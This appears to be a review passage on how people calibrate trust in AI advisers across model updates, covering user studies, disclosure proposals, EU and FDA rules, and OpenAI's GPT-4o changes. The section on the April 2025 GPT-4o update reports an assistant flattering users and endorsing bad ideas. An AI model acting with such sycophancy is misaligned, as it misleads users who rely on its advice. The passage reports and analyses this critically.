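The hidden observer introduced faults into some of the chatbot's answers. The interface displayed the chatbot's falling score, but participants' trust scores did not change after 16 of the 25 declines. Some participants may not have noticed the fault, and others may have thought it unimportant. Several said that they tolerated incomplete answers on open-ended tasks but not errors on tasks with a right answer.

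The warning had almost no observable effect. When it appeared alone during over-trust, participants' scores stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps, compared with 19 of 29 steps on which CRiDiT found no problem and was not supposed to show a warning. The warning always used the same wording and did not identify what was wrong with the answer. The more successful message in the drone experiment at least referred to the choice the user had just made.

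Biswas and colleagues point out that a user may change her mind about an adviser without changing how she uses it, and may then need help seeing what to do differently. A general reminder that the system makes mistakes does not provide that help.

Trust scores changed on 19 of the 21 steps where an extra instruction to the model accompanied the warning, rising on 14 and falling on five. During over-trust, explanations that added background information raised the participant's trust on three of four steps, when it should have fallen. Corrections narrowed the gap between the participant's trust and the chatbot's score on all six over-trust steps by raising the chatbot's score. The participant's trust also rose on three of the six, so a narrower gap does not mean that the user became more careful.

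The effect of these extra instructions is not established, because an experimenter chose when to issue them and which kind to use, without randomising either choice. Eight of the 21 instructions came within two steps of a drop in trust, so some of the later rises may have been recoveries that would have happened anyway. Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of the software rather than of its users, and they do not report whether final decisions improved.

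At the chosen thresholds, CRiDiT would also have intervened at 103 of the 144 steps, which is far too often. Some cases of over-trust arose from timing, because the chatbot's score fell before the participant had seen the faulty answer, and the participant's score could change only afterwards. In one legal session, a fault lowered the chatbot's score to 0.492 while the participant's stayed at 0.876. One step later, after she had read the answer, her score was 0.650.

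Every session also began in under-trust. Participants' initial scores averaged 0.658, and someone doing a hiring task would have needed an average questionnaire answer above 6 out of 7 to avoid an immediate alert. If a developer reset the chatbot's score to a new version's benchmark result after each update, the interface would likewise encourage users to rely on a model they had not yet tried, based on a general test that might have little to do with their work.

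### Constant prompts and triggered prompts

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, compared prompts that appear only at certain moments with prompts that appear every time. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, had a chance to change their answer, and then learned the correct one. They also rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that they had initially disagreed with, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

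One version of the interface added an explanation supporting the AI's answer when a participant's trust was below 5, and another gave reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both kinds of explanation improved decisions when shown at those times. Showing them every time worked less well and sometimes made decisions worse. For example, doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always got explanations saw so many misleading ones that they stopped believing any of them.

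A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. But a message claiming that the AI was "thinking" did not help people who trusted it too little. In a further test with a real language model, triggered explanations raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% at moments of low or high trust when the participant and the AI disagreed. The groups had only 20 to 30 people each, and they were not strictly comparable at those moments because earlier explanations could affect who later reported low or high trust.

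This interface responded to extreme trust without checking whether the adviser deserved it. A user who rated their trust in an excellent adviser at 9 out of 10 would still see arguments against its answers. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest that future work compare trust with reliability.

The interface also needed users to rate their trust after every problem, which few workplaces would tolerate. The researchers tried to infer trust from the interactions instead, but no method scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases. A detector would score 0.5 if half its alarms were false and it missed half the real cases.

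An employer could tell users to stay sceptical instead of trying to detect misplaced trust. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this at Paderborn University with 131 people, who classified either geometric shapes or images that might be fake. Participants first worked alone, then classified 216 images with simulated AI advice. The advice was about 90% accurate for three blocks, dropped to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three, then returned to 90%.

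Before the advice began, one group read that the AI generally performed well and that they should use it. The other group read similar information with more emphasis on errors, along with instructions to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Right advice accepted | 85.9% | 85.1% |

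At these rates, over 1,000 pieces of advice, sceptical participants would accept about four fewer wrong answers and reject about six more right ones. The instruction brought no overall gain, and there was some evidence that it made people benefit less from right advice. The two texts were fairly similar, so a stronger warning might have a larger effect. A warning given just as the advice got worse might also work better than one given before a long run of good advice.

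Participants' stated trust did not change reliably when the accuracy of the advice fell to 75%, but it dropped after the 60% and 45% blocks and had not recovered by the end. Their performance returned to its earlier level as soon as the advice did. Software that measured trust from ratings would have kept detecting distrust after people had gone back to using the advice well.

Constant warnings may still work in some cases. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance on a language model. But in the drone experiment, the constant reliability display made no significant difference to people who received no cue. The two displays differed in both content and setting, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

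### Learning when advice is worth following

In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) calculate whether a particular opinion is worth following, rather than estimate the user's trust. A contextual bandit is a program that learns by trial and error which option works best in which circumstances. Theirs receives the details of a case, the person's opinion, the AI's opinion and their joint decision. It picks the answer with the highest predicted reward and marks each opinion that matches this answer as trustworthy. When the outcome arrives, it updates its predictions.

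The researchers ran three such programs on data from earlier experiments about speed dating, defendants awaiting trial and growths in the bowel, and report gains of 10% to 38% in reward. The bowel data contain 8,619 diagnoses by 21 specialists. A right diagnosis earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, so the published scores can be converted to accuracy:

| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
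|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 80% |
| AI alone | 87% |
| Specialists with AI | 85% |
| Neural-network bandit | 96% |
| Linear bandit | 90% |
| Decision-tree bandit | 75% |

The choice of program made a large difference. The decision tree did worse than the specialists here, but it was the best of the three programs on the data about defendants. A hospital would need past cases to find out which program suits its work.

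The 96% figure probably overstates what doctors would gain. It assumes that they would follow every indication, but the researchers never showed the indications to live users. The specialists also each separately assessed the same set of only 504 videos, and the researchers shuffled the records before each run. The program therefore processed most growths many times and may have partly learned to recognise them, which it could not do with new patients.

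A more basic limitation is that updating the AI makes the program's knowledge outdated, as it does the doctor's. The program has learned how often the AI's opinion is right in particular circumstances, and it must relearn this from outcomes, which Henrique and Santos assume are immediate and accurate. Until it does, the doctor would have to be wary of both the AI's advice and the indicator's recommendation about whom to believe.

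### A threshold rule after an update

A simple rule can miss misplaced trust. Suppose the readmission doctor's software asks how accurate she thinks her adviser is and prompts her if its measured accuracy is more than five points below her estimate. She expects 95%, based on the old version. The new version is right 98% of the time, so the software doesn't prompt her, and she keeps accepting its errors on elderly patients.

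The hospital could apply the rule separately to ten groups of patients, including one of elderly patients. Suppose the doctor expects 98% accuracy in each group, and the software judges the new version after a fixed number of outcomes per group. The table compares a harmless update, which is 98% accurate in every group, with one that is only 90% accurate on elderly patients.

| Outcomes per group | Chance of at least one false alarm, harmless update | Chance of missing the problem with elderly patients |
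|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 35% |
| 50 | 16% | 25% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% |

With ten outcomes per group, a single error lowers a group's measured accuracy to 90% and triggers a prompt. A harmless update will usually produce such an error in at least one of the ten groups. But the faulty version also has a 35% chance of getting its first ten elderly patients right, and then the software misses the problem. Waiting for 100 outcomes per group almost eliminates false alarms, but by then the faulty version has made about ten errors on elderly patients, and the software still has a one-in-five chance of missing the problem.

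Lowering the threshold would catch more faulty updates but also raise more false alarms. Ding and colleagues set the lowest threshold for legal tasks, hoping to make their software more sensitive there, but those tasks called for a response least often because the gaps happened to be smaller. A developer needs to know how large the gaps usually are to choose a sensible threshold.

### Interruptions and the wait for data

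False alarms are a bigger problem if most updates are harmless. If one update in five has the fault with elderly patients and the software waits for 50 outcomes per group, fewer than half of its prompts would be about a real fault. A doctor who checks a few of these prompts and finds nothing wrong has good reason to start ignoring them, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue.

The sessions in these experiments lasted only a few minutes, too short to show whether that happens over a month of repeated warnings at work. In the drone study, the share of people triggering the written cue fell from 45% to 7% over the last six checkpoints, which suggests that they were learning from it, but there was no such decline with the cartoon cue.

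*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) notes that constantly monitoring information about the adviser can also increase a user's workload. It describes a method called Pred-RC, which predicts how likely a user is to rely on a machine with and without a cue, then compares the two predictions to decide whether to show the cue. This could avoid interrupting users when a cue would make no difference. But it requires data on how users respond to cues as well as data on the adviser.

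Even a well-designed prompt can appear too often. If the software warned the doctor about every elderly patient, it would interrupt her 200 times for 20 errors. It could instead warn her once about elderly patients as a group, and repeat the warning only if she kept accepting advice about them without checking it.

The software also needs to estimate the new version's reliability quickly. Collecting 100 outcomes in each of ten groups would require all 1,000 of the doctor's patients, and each outcome takes a month to arrive. Combining outcomes from all the hospital's doctors would shorten the wait, because they use the same adviser. The software would still have to estimate each doctor's trust from her own behaviour, since doctors may trust the adviser differently.

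Before release, the hospital could run the new version on the same past cases that the doctor could practise on. This would avoid most of the wait, because the hospital would know on the first day that elderly patients were the problem, provided past patients resemble current ones. The software would no longer need a trust score. As in the drone experiment, it could respond to what the user does, and prompt the doctor when she is about to accept advice on an elderly patient without checking it.

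## Update disclosure in medical AI, EU law and chat assistants

A hospital that runs a new version of its AI adviser on past cases can find out before release which patients the update affects. It then has to decide which updates to tell its doctors about and what to say. Two philosophers have proposed a rule for that decision. Lawmakers and regulators in the European Union and the United States have written rules for updating medical AI, while the developers of chat assistants have mostly set their own practices.

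### Update opacity and update cards

Hatherley defines update opacity as experts who inspect a model being unable to say why, in general, its current version gives output *y* for input *x* when a previous version gave *z* for the same input. He treats it as a special case of inference opacity, the inability to say why a model gives a certain output for a certain input. He considers update opacity most serious for people who already know and trust the earlier version.

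A doctor who disagrees with an AI adviser has to decide how far to revise her judgement, and she can't question the adviser as she would a colleague. After an update, she may also have to choose between the old version's answer and the new one's. Hatherley suspects a tired doctor may simply side with the newest version.

He considers the objection that this is a double standard, since human experts and clinical guidelines also change. He replies that a colleague can explain why her advice has changed, that small changes in training data can alter a model drastically, and that one model can affect millions of decisions. He also accepts that unexplained changes by people can do harm. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, frequent changes to the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful.

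The definition is about why the answers differ, but a user may more urgently need to know which cases the new version gets wrong. If the readmission doctor knows that it misses at-risk elderly patients, she can protect them without knowing which features caused the errors.

Hatherley suggests dynamic model reporting as one response. Developers already write model cards, short documents that report how a model performs in different conditions and for different groups, but they often fail to revise them. With dynamic reporting, they would issue an "update card" after each update or highlight the changes in the existing card. The card could cover accuracy, training data, biases, known limitations and the error boundary. It could also describe shifts in the model's general tendencies, such as becoming more likely to diagnose a certain disease.

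Hatherley doubts that the cards would do much to reduce update opacity, because they describe a version's general characteristics and not its reasoning. This objection is fair if the goal is to explain a particular changed answer, but it is weaker if the goal is to help the doctor decide which advice to check, because the entry on the error boundary gives her the information she needs for that. He also objects, more practically, that a developer who updates a model every other day could hardly maintain the cards, and that reading them would add to the doctor's work.

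He concludes that, until better methods exist, the best choice in high-stakes settings may often be an interpretable model, one simple enough for users to follow. Such a model may be less accurate, though researchers dispute how often. Users would still have to compare the versions, but if both were short decision trees, they could find the differences by reading them.

### Deciding which changes to disclose

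Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, treat the problem as one of access to usable information. On their reading, "saying why" requires a user to understand enough to identify what lies behind the difference and act on it, but does not require a full causal explanation. She may be unable to use information about an update because nobody recorded it, because it is in a technical file she cannot reach in time, or because she cannot interpret it.

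They reject halting all updates, staying silent about them, and full disclosure. If the readmission doctor received a bare notice every month and responded to each with the 220 checks calculated earlier, she would make 2,640 checks a year. She is more likely to start dismissing the notices unread, and then the one about elderly patients would help her no more than silence. She may even be worse off, because the hospital would have a record that it informed her.

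Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose a threshold. The developer first writes a trustworthiness profile, which lists the qualities that matter for the system where it is used and a way to measure each. These might include accuracy, robustness, security and the effectiveness of human oversight. The measurements at time *t* form a list of numbers, *m*(*t*).

A function then assigns each list of measurements to one of a few trustworthiness levels. In a toy example that measures only accuracy, the boundaries are at 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.97 to 0.93 leaves the system on the top level, but a fall from 0.91 to 0.89 moves it down a level, which would call for a response such as a rollback or a new legal assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer levels to a continuous scale so that small fluctuations do not keep triggering reviews, though a system whose accuracy hovers around 0.9 would still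 cross the boundary repeatedly.

An update can keep a system on the same level and still disrupt its users. For these cases, the developer calculates Δ, the distance between two lists of measurements, and discloses the update if

Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*t*ᵢ)) > ε

where *t*₀ is the date of deployment, *t*ᵢ the date of the update and ε a threshold that suits the setting. The simplest Δ adds up the absolute differences between the measurements.

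Suppose ε is 0.05 and the readmission model moves from 95% to 98% accuracy. The result depends on what the developer chose to measure:

| Profile | Old version | New version | Δ | Disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | no |
| Accuracy on younger and elderly patients | 0.9375 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.90 | 0.1625 | yes |

Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can determine the right measurements and thresholds, and they want developers to document the reasons for their choices. Even accuracy by group can miss a change, because two versions may make the same number of errors but on different elderly patients. Adding the compatibility score to the profile would reveal this. The simple sum also gives improvements and declines equal weight, but a developer can correct this by weighting declines more.

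The comparison with the deployment date creates another difficulty. Let accuracy on elderly patients change over five updates, with ε still at 0.05:

| Update | Accuracy | Distance from deployment | Distance from previous version | Distance from the version users last heard about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.06, disclose | 0.02 | 0.06, disclose |
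| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06, disclose | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.06, disclose | 0.06, disclose |

Comparing each version with the one before would miss the gradual decline. The proposed rule detects the decline but repeats the disclosure at update 4, when nothing has changed. It then requires no disclosure at update 5, although doctors who have learned to check elderly patients could now stop. Comparing each version with the one users last heard about avoids both mistakes, at least for doctors who read the earlier notice.

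### The stroke example

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the rule with an imagined system for emergency stroke care. It uses brain scans, when symptoms began, the patient's age and a stroke score. It recommends treating the patient on site, transferring her to a specialist centre, or monitoring and reassessing her. Doctors have little time to decide, so they depend on what they have learned about the system's behaviour.

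After eight months, a firmware upgrade changes the images from the hospital network's CT scanners. The provider retrains the model on newer cases and adjusts its decision threshold to correct a small shift in false positives. Overall performance improves slightly, and the system stays at its highest trustworthiness level.

Cases from after the upgrade are overrepresented in the new training data, so the model now weighs features of the blood-flow scans differently. It recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores. Its recommendations for borderline patients flip more often, and the pattern of overnight alerts changes. Together these differences raise Δ above the threshold, although none of them lowers the system's level.

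The provider then discloses the update in layers. A banner in the triage software shows the date and the warning "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." One tap opens a summary of which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction, and how the changes affect the work. A separate log records the technical evidence for auditors, so frontline doctors don't have to read it.

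The banner points doctors to the right patients, but "may differ" is vague for someone with minutes to decide. It would take no more space to write that the system now recommends transfer more often for patients over 75 with moderate scores. Even then, the doctor would not know whether the extra transfers were right. The provider should have evidence on that before release, and the hospital could explain it at a staff meeting instead of during an emergency.

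In the same example, a registrar wrongly keeps a patient under observation four days after the update, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained staff when it installed the system, but neither can show that the registrar knew about the change. Ferrario and Hatherley want users or their organisations to acknowledge each disclosure, so that reviewers can later establish who knew what.

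Ferrario and Hatherley also claim that decisions made after a user acknowledges the disclosure take place under conditions of appropriate reliance. The study by Li and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because telling people that an AI was overconfident did not significantly improve their decisions. An acknowledgement shows only that someone pressed a button, and it could shift blame from the provider to a registrar who pressed it at the start of a night shift. Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested the threshold or the banner with users and leave this to future work.

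### What EU law counts as a substantial modification

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and tools for hiring or credit assessment. Before selling such a system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the legal requirements. The system needs a new assessment if it later undergoes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

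Under Article 43 in the European Commission's online text, changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because the more broadly they define the original assessment, the fewer later updates will need a new one.

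The rule was not meant to measure how much users have to relearn. A provider could plan a retraining that moves most of a model's errors to different patients and still avoid a new assessment, as long as the model stays within its documented limits. A small change outside the plan could require a new assessment even if users would never notice it. Ferrario and Hatherley designed their threshold for legally permitted updates that still affect how people should use the system.

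CERRE describes a hospital in which this gap spreads from one system to others. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and System C uses it to set the alarm for patients recovering on the ward. System D uses C's output to help manage beds and discharges. The provider of A retrains it on data from more recent patients, which improves its accuracy for elderly people. The update follows a plan the provider declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification.

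However, a high-risk score from A now refers to a different range of patients, and B and C may receive inputs outside the range on which their providers tested them. C sets tighter alarms for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients. If the new version of A moves a frail patient to a lower risk class, C may warn the nurse later than before. Nobody has updated C, so the nurse would not be notified under a disclosure rule that covers only changes to C itself. The hospital would have to trace where A's scores go and inform the people who use the final outputs.

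### What EU providers must tell users, and when

The European Commission's text of Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to include in the instructions the system's expected accuracy, any changes the provider determined in advance, and necessary maintenance, including software updates. Providers must include performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

This information goes to the deployer, which in medicine is usually the hospital. The article does not separately require a notice after each update, and it does not require the provider to inform individual doctors. It does require correct information, so if an update changes the stated accuracy, the provider would presumably have to revise the instructions. But the doctor could still learn about the change late or not at all, depending on what the hospital does with the revised instructions.

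The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. A hospital could use this duty as a reason to brief doctors about updates, but the wording doesn't mention updates.

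The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's annotated text, Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I. National Law Review gives employment and credit assessment as examples of Annex III uses, and medical devices as an example of Annex I products. The Commission may limit some duties, including those in Article 13, for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

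CERRE recommends that the Commission's forthcoming guidelines include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. Users would benefit if the guidelines also covered when a permitted change makes the existing instructions incorrect.

### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers of AI medical devices to seek advance approval for certain updates through a predetermined change control plan. Updates that stay within the authorised plan do not need a new submission. Ferrario and Hatherley describe an earlier version of the scheme, in which the manufacturer specified the changes it expected and a protocol for making them safely, then monitored the device in use. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing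 them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

In the guidance, the FDA also recommends that labelling state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know updates may change its performance, inputs or use. Manufacturers should revise the labelling as they carry out the plan and explain how they will inform users of changes. They may follow these recommendations or propose another approach that meets the law.

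This gives users more information than a plan that only the regulator sees. But a standing statement that performance may change helps the readmission doctor no more than the bare notices discussed earlier.

The conditions in the plan may protect her more than the label does, because they can stop a harmful update from being released. Suppose the plan requires a retrained model to be at least 95% accurate overall, and the new version is right about 98% of all patients but only 90% of elderly ones. That version passes. If the plan required 95% accuracy in each age group, it would fail, and the manufacturer would have to correct it or seek separate approval.

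### Estimating an update's effect from an earlier trial

Meeting an accuracy target does not show that patients will do better. A randomised trial could test that, but a trial for every version of a model would take too long and cost too much. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) work out how much a hospital can infer about a new version from a trial of earlier ones.

In the trial, some hospitals use one version of the model, others use another, and a control group uses none. To evaluate a version that was not in the trial, the researchers check, for each type of patient, whether any version in the trial gave the same output as the new version would. If so, those patients' outcomes provide evidence about the new version. If not, the researchers allow for both the worst and the best possible outcome.

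Trust enters because clinicians may respond differently to the same alert from a reliable model and an unreliable one. Chen and Oberst represent a patient's outcome as

*Y* = *f*(*A*, *X*, *M*, noise)

where *A* is the model's output, *X* describes the patient and *M* is the model's overall performance. They assume that the same output from a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome. An outcome with a worse model therefore gives a lower limit for the new one, and an outcome with a better model gives an upper limit. They also assume that when the model gives a neutral output, such as no alert, clinicians act as they would without any model.

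Their simulation has four equal-sized groups of patients, numbered here from highest to lowest risk of developing a disease. An alert raises the survival rate by at least 50 percentage points in groups 2, 3 and 4, but by only 10 to 20 points in group 1, where clinicians are probably already paying attention. The figures below follow from the published settings, and the limits do not account for sampling error.

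| Version | Groups with alerts | Accuracy in predicting disease | Actual survival | Limits inferred from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In trial, first | 2 | 42.5% | 43.6% | |
| In trial, second | 3 and 4 | 37.5% | 56.9% | |
| New, first | 2, 3 and 4 | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| New, second | 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

The second new version is more accurate, but the trial is enough to show that the first saves more patients, because the first version's lower limit is above the second's upper limit. The second version's limits are wide because no version in the trial issued alerts for group 1. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend that trials include several models with different outputs, and warn against deploying an update based on its accuracy alone.

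The assumptions about trust are less likely to hold for people who have used an older version. Suppose the readmission doctor discovers that the 98% model makes errors on elderly patients and begins to reject its advice about them. She may reject a correct recommendation that she would have accepted from the 95% model. The patient would then do worse even though the output is the same and the new model is better on average, which contradicts the assumption. Chen and Oberst acknowledge that a single performance number may be too simple and that performance in subgroups may matter.

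They provide ways to check the assumptions against trial data. For instance, if two versions agree about a group of patients but the better-performing version leads to worse outcomes for that group, the assumption about performance is false. But this check compares clinicians who used different versions throughout the trial, not clinicians who switched between them, so it can miss the burden of relearning altogether. A trial could measure that burden by switching some hospitals to the second version halfway through and comparing them with hospitals that had used it from the start.

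### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

General-purpose chat assistants have no approved purpose against which to compare an update. CERRE notes that they usually lack the initial conformity assessment on which the idea of substantial modification depends. A report by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, discusses how to measure changes in a modified model's behaviour to help decide whether it counts as a new model under the Act. Such measurements could help regulators classify a model, but users would still need to know which answers had changed.

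Users may also use a new version before its release. CERRE describes tests in which developers randomly assign some users of an existing product to an updated model and compare the responses. These tests give developers feedback that fixed benchmarks cannot, though its content depends on the questions developers ask.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the assistant flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In a public review on 2 May, it said that its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly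 off.

In Ferrario and Hatherley's terms, the profile did not measure the quality that changed, so a lower threshold would not have helped. Users' approval was also a poor guide. People may like an assistant that agrees with them. Similarly, participants in the game experiment were just as satisfied with demonstrations that led them to accept harmful updates.

OpenAI also said it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little detail. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future and to explain known limitations. This is the company's own account of its practice, and it does not show whether better notes would have changed how users acted on the advice.

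Sycophancy makes that hard to measure, because a user will seem to have followed the assistant's advice when it praised a plan she already had. A researcher would have to record the user's plan before she asked the assistant, then check whether the assistant made her more confident in a mistake.

The rollback limited the harm because it restored behaviour that most users already knew, and after only a few days they had little to unlearn. If OpenAI had waited six months, everyone who had adjusted to the update would have had to adjust again.

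### Replacing and retiring GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it ChatGPT's default, and began removing GPT-4o and other older models from the menu. Many users objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's manner and others because the change disrupted their work. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had underestimated how much some people valued GPT-4o.

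On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

| Event | Notice | Access to the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No advance announcement | OpenAI restored it for everyone after a few days |
| Switch to GPT-5, August 2025 | Launch announcement on the day | OpenAI restored it for paying users within days |
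| Retirement of GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | Ended in ChatGPT for most users |

The complaints show that people noticed the change and disliked it, but not that GPT-5 gave them worse advice or that they made worse decisions with it. A user may miss a familiar tone while getting better answers, or be content with a new version whose errors she has not discovered. People who complain in public are also not a representative sample. The Reddit study that recommended keeping established models available has the same limitation, because online discussions can show what bothers users but not how often they follow wrong advice.

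OpenAI's usage figure measures something else, the share of users who kept choosing GPT-4o. A small share can still be many people, since 0.1% of 100 million users is 100,000. These users may have had the most to relearn, or they may simply have liked GPT-4o, and the figure can't distinguish between the two groups.

Continued access to the old model lets users postpone the switch and compare the versions on their own work. It does not help if they keep using a model that gives worse advice, and two weeks may be too short for someone who uses the assistant only occasionally. A developer could test its value by giving some users, chosen at random, an extra month with the old model. All users, with or without the extra month, would then answer questions with known solutions, first alone and then with the new model's advice. Comparing the two groups would show whether the extra month helped people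 recognise the new model's errors or only delayed learning about them.

Businesses that build on OpenAI's programming interface can often request a dated version of a model and keep using it until OpenAI shuts it down, an option ordinary ChatGPT users lack. This gives businesses time to compare the old version with its replacement and tell their staff which answers have changed before anyone has to rely on the new ones.
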